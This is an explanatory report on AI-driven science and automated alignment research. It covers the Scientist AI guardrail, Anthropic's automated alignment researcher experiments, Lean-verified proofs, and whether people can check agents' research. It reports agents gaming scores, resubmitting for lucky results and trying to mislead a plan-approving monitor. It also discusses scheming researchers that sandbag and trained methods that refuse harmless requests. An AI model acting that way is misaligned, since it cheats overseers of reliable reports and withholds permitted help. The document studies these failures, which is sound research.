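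Bengio and colleagues illustrate *R* with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose the chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 critical replies to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make all of them. But errors in neural networks are often related, and a single blind spot for gradual manipulation might produce all 10,000. The theorem does not assume independence. The paper also acknowledges that dangerous predictors could be much more common if training barely penalises the harmful errors. Tests could show that *R* is too large but could not prove that it is small.

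Some of the predictor's knowledge could also stay hidden. The predictor must output, in ordinary language, the claims that its more carefully reasoned answers depend on, and training penalises claims whose probabilities are mutually inconsistent. Bengio and colleagues say this only partly solves the problem, because the network could encode beliefs that it cannot express in words.

The proof covers only harm from goals that arise inside the predictor, not harm from honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or interactions between several predictors. The paper specifies how developers must label the training data but gives no algorithm for doing so and leaves experiments to future work. The paper makes the safety argument precise enough to test, but it is not evidence that a working Scientist AI would be safe.

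### A better rule for the guardrail

The 2026 paper also changes the guardrail's rule so that it blocks an action if the action would raise the odds of harm too much. This matters when waiting is risky too. Suppose the program in the example carried a 2.3% risk of data loss. If leaving the servers alone carried a 2% risk, running the program would raise the odds of a loss by only about 16%, but if leaving them alone carried a 0.1% risk, running it would multiply the odds by about 24. The rule assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice, which may not be true during an emergency repair.

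Small increases in risk can also compound over a long project. If each of 500 approved steps multiplied the odds of harm by 1.01, a risk of 0.1% would grow to almost 13%. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the safety of the whole sequence as a separate assumption, which developers would have to check. One solution they suggest is a risk budget that all the steps share. The problem is particularly important for research agents, which may take thousands of steps in one project.

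### A predictor in a loop

A simple program could turn Scientist AI into an agent. The program would prompt it for what an agent should do next to reach some goal, carry out the answer, add the result to the next prompt and repeat. The combined system would have memory and a goal, even though Scientist AI itself would still have neither.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and Gwern's argument about tools suggests that users will want to do it. They reply that another copy of Scientist AI should check the answers, while security measures and laws stop people from removing the check. The 2026 paper places any agency in the surrounding program, where people can read and audit its rules. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes a software patch while the predictor forecasts the consequences. It argues that developers need to combine this forecast with independent verification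 and controls on the rest of the system.

Goals written in a program that people can read are easier to inspect than goals hidden in a neural network. But a readable program can still pursue a harmful goal, and the 2026 proof does not cover agents built around the predictor.

### Theories the system misses

Exact averaging is impossible for most real questions. To work out whether wet grass means that it rained, the system would have to consider every other possible cause, including snow, sprinklers and all their combinations. Scientist AI would instead approximate the answer with a neural network. Bengio and colleagues argue that the approximation should improve with more computing power, because the training problem has a single correct solution. They expect agents, by contrast, to become more dangerous with more computing power.

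However, a guardrail has limited computing power, so it could miss an important theory. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, which shows the height of one place at a time. In the earlier example, a guardrail whose theories did not include malware would estimate the risk at 0.34% and allow the program to run. That estimate would be justified if a malware test had come back clean, but here the guardrail would have overlooked the danger.

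Developers could make the system safer by giving it every theory that scientists have already proposed and by setting a stricter limit when its estimates are uncertain. Neither precaution would reliably protect against a danger that nobody has thought of. When Bengio and colleagues made their proposal in 2025, researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in specialised fields.

### Predictions that change what they predict

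People act on predictions, so even an AI that only answers questions can influence the world. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) suggests restricting such an AI to a short list of answers that people believe are safe. But even a list of probabilities can influence events. For example, a forecast of a 5% chance that a bank will fail might keep its customers calm, while a forecast of 90% might make them withdraw their money. Either forecast could be correct once published, so a system that picks one helps determine whether the bank fails.

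The 2025 proposal would ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This removes the opportunity to influence events, but the forecast may be wrong once people do see it. The 2026 paper treats publishing a forecast as an action and looks for a probability *q* that stays correct after publication:

*q* = P(*Y* | *X*, publish *q*)

If several values of *q* satisfy this, the surrounding program selects one using rules that people have chosen and audited, such as preferring the less harmful outcome. The problem is small in much of natural science, since a protein folds the same way whatever anyone predicts. It is more serious for forecasts about markets, elections or the future of AI.

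### Could it compete with agents?

Bengio and colleagues expect competition between companies and between countries to favour more autonomous AI. They think only global coordination can solve this problem, and hope that governments will find it easier to agree if a safer system such as Scientist AI offers many of the same benefits. Scientist AI would probably be at its greatest disadvantage in software and AI research, where human steps slow the work most.

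Its abilities are also unproven. The 2025 proposal argues that a system that learns how the world works should need less real data than a language model. The 2026 paper argues that labelling the data removes none of the information that language models learn from. Both arguments are plausible, but neither paper tests its argument on a system large enough to compete with current models.

Companies that insist on using agents could still use Scientist AI as a guardrail. Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, or the agent may find ways around it. This will be difficult because they want to train the full system from scratch while agents continue to improve. For the short term, they suggest adapting an existing language model to estimate risks, but that model might keep some of the human-like tendencies that Scientist AI is meant to avoid.

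## Can research agents do the safety research?

Research agents can already make progress on alignment problems when a program can score the results. Nobody has shown that they can do the rest of alignment research, such as deciding what to measure or judging whether a new model is safe.

Safety research is also the strongest reason for building these agents. Human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, so if agents speed up the rest of AI research, safety work done without them will fall behind. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that AI companies have effectively admitted they will have to hand safety work to AI once AI systems can improve themselves.

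### A plan older than the agents

In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed building an AI system just good enough to help align more capable ones. He called it a minimum viable product (MVP) for alignment, after the business term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. People would have to build a system they could trust to help, and they would still need to recognise its good work, but they would not have to solve the whole alignment problem themselves.

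OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) made this a company goal. OpenAI set out to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. It gave itself four years and promised 20% of the computing power it had already secured. Leike led the new team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, after both men announced they were leaving. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he worked on an experiment with automated alignment researchers in 2026.

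The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the most detailed case for the plan in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He defines an alignment MVP as AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build an aligned superintelligence on their own, they could also build the MVP, which would help them finish sooner. Even if they couldn't, they might still be able to build the MVP.

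This is a good argument for trying the MVP first, but it does not show that either goal is achievable. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous. Carlsmith answers that the first automated researchers need only match human experts, and people can keep supervising them. Without automated researchers, alignment might turn out to be easy, AI progress might be slow, governments might agree on a long pause, or people might create digital copies of human brains to do the research quickly. Carlsmith thinks it would be unwise to count on any of these.

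### Research that people can test

How far agents can help depends on how well people can judge their work. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Whether a measurement improves | Making a model cheat less often on a test |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether auditors can find a hidden objective in a model |
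| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Deciding whether all the evidence shows that a model is safe |

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating alignment research that relies on experiments, because people have a good record of judging work in experimental sciences such as physics and biology. Alignment experiments also have some advantages over those in other sciences, since researchers can examine a model's internal workings and repeat a test at computer speed. He worries most about alignment research that resembles philosophy or forecasting the distant future, where people have a much weaker record and disagreements can persist because nobody can run a decisive test.

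His solution is to automate the testable research first and use it to find better ways of judging the rest. For example, agents could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether hearing two AI systems debate helps those people notice them. They could also study whether models trained on easy problems give good answers to harder ones that people can still check. Good results would be some evidence about problems too hard to check, but how much is uncertain, because a model could behave differently once nobody can tell whether it is right.

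Carlsmith thinks the plan could fail because of poor evaluation, scheming or a lack of resources. Evaluation fails if agents cheat, tell people what they want to hear, or produce work that nobody knows how to assess. Resources include time, computing power and data. Alignment is a young field, so developers have few examples of excellent work to train an agent on and few experts to give it feedback.

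### Nine agents and one score

In April 2026, Anthropic tested research agents on weak-to-strong supervision, an alignment problem with a clear score. As Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains, a weak model teaches a stronger one, and the aim is for the student to become better than its teacher. The teacher stands in for people, and the student for future AI systems that are smarter than people.

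The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct answers instead of the teacher's. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 70% of the time has a PGR of 0.5.

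The main task in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. With the invented accuracies above, the researchers' student would be right 64.6% of the time and the agents' student 79.4%. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

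Each agent had its own sandbox and could submit answers to a server that returned the PGR. The agents shared their findings on a forum and could download one another's code. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress. Prescribing a fixed workflow also made the results worse, because it stopped agents from trying a small test before committing to a long experiment.

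One of their unusual methods scored each training example by how well the teacher's label fitted the student's internal representation of the data, then trained the student on only the highest-scoring half. It reached a PGR of 0.75.

The comparison with people is tilted in the agents' favour, because the two researchers had less time and were tuning other people's methods. If they worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours on the problem, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit as many answers as they liked, which let them adapt their methods to the test. Their results on new kinds of data are therefore more informative than their test scores. The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human result. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding.

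The agents also gamed the score. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. In coding, where the student was supposed to predict whether a program was correct, an agent ran the programs and used the results. Agents tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. They also worked out some of the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

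Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. But Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the test, the agents found new ones. Research agents can therefore exploit a test in ways its designers didn't foresee, even on a problem chosen for its clear score.

Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using Anthropic's own training systems. The improvement of half a point was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical account identifies it as one that had reached only 0.78. The result fits Anthropic's warning that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given, but a single trial of one method does not show that the agents' ideas can't work at production scale.

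### Ten alignment failures

Agents that try to improve several measures at once should find it harder to exploit the quirks of any one. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied this approach to ten kinds of failure. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to train a small open model. The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks (standard tests), but the researchers hid another benchmark from them.

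Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents could not train on benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model, and a monitor read their code before it ran. The researchers rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

They measured the share of the safety gap closed, which is the improvement divided by the distance from the model's original score to a perfect one. They combined the shares from different benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. For two benchmarks, this is the square root of the product of the two shares, so closing 80% of one gap and 5% of the other gives 20%, compared with an ordinary average of 42.5%.

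| Failure | What the model does wrong | Safety gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group drive what it writes | 60% |
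| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

The best method for each failure also improved the model's result on the hidden benchmark. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and to almost all the tests with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor puts a model through simulated situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. These results are much better evidence of a real change than the single score in the April experiment.

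However, the percentages can make the methods look more effective than they are. Petri rates misbehaviour from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. The winning method for deception closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks but reduced the Petri score only from 7.5 to 5.7, while a method that the agents ranked in the middle reached 5.4. On prompt injection, the winner cut the score from 8.7 to 2.1, but a mid-ranked method achieved most of that improvement too.

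In a follow-up on jailbreaks, three teams of agents each tried to improve results on a single benchmark. All three succeeded, but their best methods brought almost no average improvement on benchmarks they had not seen. Some methods also scored well by making the model refuse harmless requests. On one benchmark, the methods rejected for this reason had closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for those that passed. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a revised version of the study, drops "reliably" from the title and describes the methods as only "largely" preserving general capability.

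### The comparison with 28 researchers

Anthropic paid 28 human researchers to propose training methods for the same benchmarks. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea for each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

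The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, though, while the agents received a score after every attempt. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts at each failure, so some of its lead was probably luck. For three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero and also passed the capability check. This may reflect the difficulty of designing a training method without testing it more than the researchers' ability. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks, agents searching for promising methods and people refining them. They do not treat it as a direct comparison.

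In a second, fairer comparison, the researchers started 30 runs from the human ideas and let agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well, which suggests that agents working on a clearly scored problem gain little from an expert's starting point. The agents still relied on earlier human research, because every run began with a survey of published methods. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one published technique, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers.

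### A weaker model training a stronger one

The plan to automate alignment research depends on each generation of AI helping to align a more capable one. To test this, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to make an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 safer. Opus 4.8 scores slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on a general capability index. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

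This is encouraging, but the two models were close in ability (156 and 158 on the index), and the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 also chose among its solutions using Petri scores, the same measure used in the final comparison. The researchers did not test whether the improvement would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Audits may also miss the most serious problems. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations failed to detect severe misalignment in one model during its training, even though the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. An agent that trains a model to do well on evaluations like these could leave such misalignment in place.

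### Cheating in the August experiment

Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to read the agents' 1,601 transcripts, including their written reasoning, and found cheating attempts in 39. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three in its rankings, and none became a reported result.

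Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. But the 2.4% rate is a minimum, because the monitor ran on the same model as the agents and could share their blind spots.

### Will capability research pull ahead?

Automated safety research could succeed and still fall behind research that makes models more capable. Researchers who want a more capable model can usually train it, measure whether it improved and adjust the training. Bowkis and colleagues explain that alignment researchers can't safely put a powerful model where it could do serious harm and see whether it does, so they have to interpret indirect evidence. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI is especially good at AI research because companies try hard to make it so, and because the results are easy to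 check and improve step by step.

In an invented example, agents instantly do 90% of the work of capability research but only 60% of the work of safety research. By Amdahl's law, described earlier, capability research would then go ten times as fast and safety research only 2.5 times as fast.

Carlsmith replies that capability research has many of the same problems. Agents that cheat or flatter their users also spoil commercial projects, so companies have a strong incentive to fix these faults. Alignment experiments also often need less computing power than capability experiments, which would help safety research keep up if a chip shortage slowed capability research. But a company that wrongly judges a dangerous model to be safe may be unable to undo the mistake, whereas it can repeat a failed training run.

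Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods will let developers train agents for research that is hard to score, but this remains untested. Slow experiments may be another difficulty. The agents in the August experiment could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to train. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only after a model has worked for days, and experiments on those failures would be much slower.

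### Will companies pay for it?

A company with capable research agents would have to choose how many to assign to safety, and OpenAI's record is discouraging. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team who said it never received close to the promised amount. OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. One source said the company had never explained whether the promise meant 20% in each of four years or 5% a year. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not comment, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

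The essay *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* argues that safety work is already neglected compared with capability work. It also warns against waiting for a very capable AI and then just asking it to "do alignment research". Developers would need to prepare the projects and safeguards beforehand.

One reply is that safety teams could get far more done without a larger share of the budget. If agents multiplied a company's research labour by 100, a safety team that kept a 5% share of that labour would have 100 times as much. But the other 95% would grow just as quickly, so the extra safety work would be enough only if alignment did not become much harder as models improved.

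Agents also need chips, which add to the cost of their time. In the August study, an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. But when Chen and colleagues moved to larger open models, each run used 12 agents with eight chips apiece for a week, or about 16,000 hours of chip time. Safety research on the largest models would need many more chips, and would compete for them with projects that make money.

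### What if the researcher is scheming?

An agent with a hidden objective might deliberately do safety research badly or hold back its best work. Carlsmith thinks current models are unlikely to be scheming, and that the first agents able to match expert alignment researchers may not scheme either, because someone can contribute to a long-term project without having long-term goals. If they did scheme, developers would have to detect and prevent it, or use the agents only for work that people could check very thoroughly. Carlsmith finds relying on scheming agents frightening and would first look for another plan, such as slowing AI development. Anthropic's experiments are weak evidence about this danger, since Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Bowkis and colleagues warn that honest research can contain errors that nobody notices, so even agents with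 no hidden objective could mislead their developers.

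## Can people check what research agents produce?

People can check some of what research agents produce almost perfectly, such as mathematical proofs written in a form that a computer can verify. Checking is much harder when the quality of the work is a matter of judgement, as it is when agents study whether an AI system is safe.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Claude tried to settle the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026 but did not succeed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he found with Claude. He published only a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

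Lean relies on a small program called the kernel, which compares each step with a fixed set of logical rules. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, if the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, no matter who or what found the proof. Nobody had to trust Claude or read 17 million lines. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct because it met four conditions:

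- The formal statement is the real Riemann hypothesis. Experts had vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people reported that it did.
- The code proves that exact statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it. Two of these checkers come with their own proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

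Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that he ran them on his university's servers and found no errors. He also confirmed a shorter version, about 76,000 lines long, that a team at Anthropic produced with Claude five days after the original.

Until recently, writing out every step took too much work for most proofs. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

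A verified proof can still be hard to understand, so mathematicians can rely on the theorem before they can learn much from its proof. Two days after the release, Maier wrote that nobody could explain the whole argument, including Alpöge. Alpöge's draft in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's 265-page guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler claims but doesn't prove them.

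### What a proof checker leaves to people

A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but people have to check that it proves the intended statement. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, illustrates this with a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, in which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3 and *a*, *b* and *c* are natural numbers. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, although it has no valid proof.

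An expert would spot that mistake immediately, but some statements depend on far more code. A recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, requires more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. If an agent wrote those definitions as well as the proof, somebody has to read them.

Readers can also overestimate what a computer has checked. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI never claimed it covered more. Three other papers, none with Lean code, were retracted because of a sign error.

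### Research with weaker checks

Most research has no equivalent of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Ding and colleagues rank the available checks by strength. Formal verifiers come first, followed by programs that test a result and by physical measurements. Human judgement and the opinions of AI models are near the bottom.

| Research | Available check | What people still have to judge |
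|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | A proof checker | Whether the formal statement means what they intend |
| Algorithms and optimisation | A program that scores the result | Whether the score rewards the right thing |
| Chemistry and biology | A laboratory experiment | Whether the measurement shows what it seems to show |
| Safety of an AI system | Many indirect tests | How relevant each test is and what they show together |

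A scoring program is a weaker check than a proof because agents can exploit its gaps. Ganesan's agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within a single round of attempts. Physical results can also be misleading. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, was reported to have made dozens of inorganic compounds, but later scrutiny raised doubts about how it had identified them.

Some checks also take more work than others. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) points out that checking a model's prediction in the physical sciences often means doing the experiment. Agents that produce more predictions may then only lengthen the queue for the laboratory.

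### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argued that people could badly misjudge agents' safety research even if no agent was scheming. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. Proving a theorem is crisp, while deciding what a research paper implies is fuzzy.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even though they would struggle to write down the rule they use. The danger comes from fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge, because an agent trained on their approval learns their mistakes.

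The most important of these tasks is estimating the probability that the next model is scheming. Because a direct test would be too dangerous, researchers rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and studies of weaker models. They have to decide how much evidence each substitute provides about scheming, then combine that evidence. Even work that seems clear-cut involves such decisions. An agent that searches for misbehaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how realistic to make the situation and how to describe ambiguous results.

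Scientists have always made errors of judgement. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity led them to abandon the idea. Science recovers from such mistakes because later work exposes them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research may not be able to recover in this way, because a mistaken assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

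Their argument is therefore much stronger for safety assessments than for ordinary science. If an agent's study of wetlands is wrong, other researchers can correct it a year later with little harm.

### Why agents' errors may be harder to find

Training can remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave those they don't. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors, and reviewers would catch 90 of them. Developers then train the agent on the reviewers' approval, which eliminates 81 of those 90 errors and none of the other ten. The reports now contain 19 errors, nine that reviewers catch and ten that they miss. The reports are much better, and reviewers may become more confident, but they now miss more than half of the remaining errors instead of a tenth.

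The training could also add errors if a persuasive but mistaken argument wins more approval than a correct one full of caveats. Human researchers also want approval, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the pressure to win it to be stronger for agents.

Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose if the name is visible to the model being tested. A person would be unlikely to make that mistake. An agent could also reveal the purpose through clues too subtle for any reviewer to notice.

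More capable agents might use concepts that people can't follow at all. They might also design their own measures of safety, and a flaw in one measure would then affect every later study that tried to improve results on it. In Anthropic's experiments with automated alignment researchers, people still chose the measures.

These reasons support Bowkis and colleagues' prediction that agents' errors will be harder to find than people's, but their paper does not directly compare how often reviewers miss each.

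### Ten clean studies

Several correct studies can still lead to a wrong conclusion if they share a weakness. Suppose researchers initially think there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming. Agents run ten studies, each of which would miss scheming half the time but would never report it falsely. All ten studies find no scheming.

Let *q* be the probability that a scheming model would get ten clean results. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is scheming is now:

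0.2 × *q* / (0.2 × *q* + 0.8)

If the studies are independent, *q* is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and the probability falls to about 0.02%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies share a flaw, such as a mistaken theory of how AI systems behave, that guarantees a clean result. Then *q* is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.101, and the probability is about 2.5%, roughly a hundred times as high.

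| Clean studies | If the studies are independent | With a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 12.1% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |

In the right-hand column, ten more studies of the same kind barely reduce the risk. One more study that lacked the shared flaw but missed scheming half the time would cut it from 2.5% to about 1.2%. Developers who can easily run thousands of studies should therefore care more about how different the studies are than how many there are.

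Human research has shared flaws too, since scientists learn the same methods and make the same assumptions. Agents add another source of shared flaws, because many copies may have the same weights and training data. Bowkis and colleagues warn that it can be hard to see which results share a flaw, and that this can change suddenly. For instance, several studies might assume that a model can't manipulate its own training. If the next model learned to do so, all of those studies would become unreliable at once.

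### How well do AI reviewers find errors?

If agents produce more research than people can read, other AI systems will have to review much of it. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Some errors were false statements and others were deletions of important information. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors for about 30 cents a paper, while the worst caught 30.

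Together, the systems caught 93 of the errors. That is a good result, but it also shows how much their weaknesses overlap. If the 11 systems in the main comparison had missed errors independently, the chance of even one error escaping them all would have been only about 1.5%. Seven escaped, and all seven were deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took, and no system flagged that some measures might have been left out.

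Litvak did not measure how many comments were false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers in its most successful run, so a person would still have to sort through about 50 per paper. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) adds that AI reviews overlap with one another much more than human reviews do, so adding AI reviewers may help less than adding human ones.

Tests like Litvak's mostly cover errors that somebody can point to. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a benchmark that covers citations, calculations and internal consistency, but omits novelty, missing controls and the interpretation of results because these generally lack a clear right answer. Good scores on clear-cut errors may therefore be weak evidence of a reviewer's judgement on questions that lack one.

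Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, came closer to testing judgement. They took 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, removed the results and asked 12 models whether each plan could properly test its hypothesis. On average, the models approved 92% of the sound proposals but also 74% of the unsound ones. When told to reject anything not clearly strong, they approved only 20% of the unsound proposals, but just 36% of the sound ones.

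Suppose a research agent has 100 ideas, half of them sound. With the ordinary instruction, a typical model would approve 46 sound ideas and 37 unsound ones. With the strict instruction, it would approve 18 sound ideas and 10 unsound ones. The agent would waste fewer experiments but lose most of its sound ideas, and more than a third of the approved ideas would still be unsound.

The labels in this test are imperfect because they come from conference reviewers who had seen the full papers, including the results. Twelve machine learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals without seeing the results, and the models had still approved 65% of those the researchers considered unsound. Newer models may do better. In the main test, GPT-5.4 approved 35% of the unsound proposals, and the much older GPT-4o approved 94%.

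### Can reviewers see what the agent did?

A finished paper may not contain enough information to reveal a fault. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study by Luo and colleagues of hidden methodological failures in the work of two research systems. Half the work was sound and half was faulty, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Audits based only on the papers were 53.7% accurate, and accuracy rose to 81.5% with the records of how the systems had done the research. Fujimura's reviewer, which caught the overstated abstract, also had the full records.

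Many developers don't publish such records. Ding and colleagues found that 83% of the 24 research systems they examined came with public code. Only 38% came with execution traces, which record what a system did, or the random seeds needed to repeat a run. The same share reported a method for checking that an idea was new. These figures cover mostly AI research, where sharing records is relatively easy.

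Better records would be an easy improvement, but they only help if people use them. It is also uncertain whether safety researchers would notice faults in agents' work. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes giving researchers deliberately faulty outputs, without warning, to see what they catch. Its author now thinks most of the plan would not work in its current form.

### How much checking do scientists do?

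Scientists who use AI already spend a good deal of time checking its output. In the September survey of 637 scientists mentioned earlier, 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter, Codreanu told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) gives fuller results from the survey.

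Checking is still worthwhile at these rates, since a scientist who saves seven hours a week and spends a quarter of that on checking keeps more than five hours. But the survey measured how long scientists spent checking, not how many errors they found. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted keen users of AI. Most used AI to help with their own work and were not reviewing whole projects that agents had carried out.

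In the same survey, about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. If research agents produce more hypotheses and laboratory capacity does not grow, people will test a smaller share of them.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request required more expertise. This suggests that they concentrate their effort where errors are more likely or harder to spot. They could also have checked the answers to the other two thirds elsewhere.

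### Debate

Scalable oversight methods help people supervise AI systems on work they could not judge unaided. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue about a claim and a person decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the AI Security Institute's paper, proposed debate with colleagues in 2018.

For example, one agent might argue that a model is safe because it passed an honesty test, and its opponent might reply that the model could detect that it was being tested. If both agents agree that the conclusion depends on this point, the person needs to examine only the evidence about it. This process is meant to make a dishonest agent lose, because its opponent can point to the weakest step in its argument.

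This works best when the argument is a chain of deductions, since one false step invalidates it. A safety assessment is more like the ten studies above. Finding a fault in one study makes the conclusion less certain, but how much less depends on how the other nine are related to it. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing forms of debate don't solve this problem.

The person must also be able to settle the disputed point, but experts might disagree about whether the model recognised the test, even after hearing both sides.

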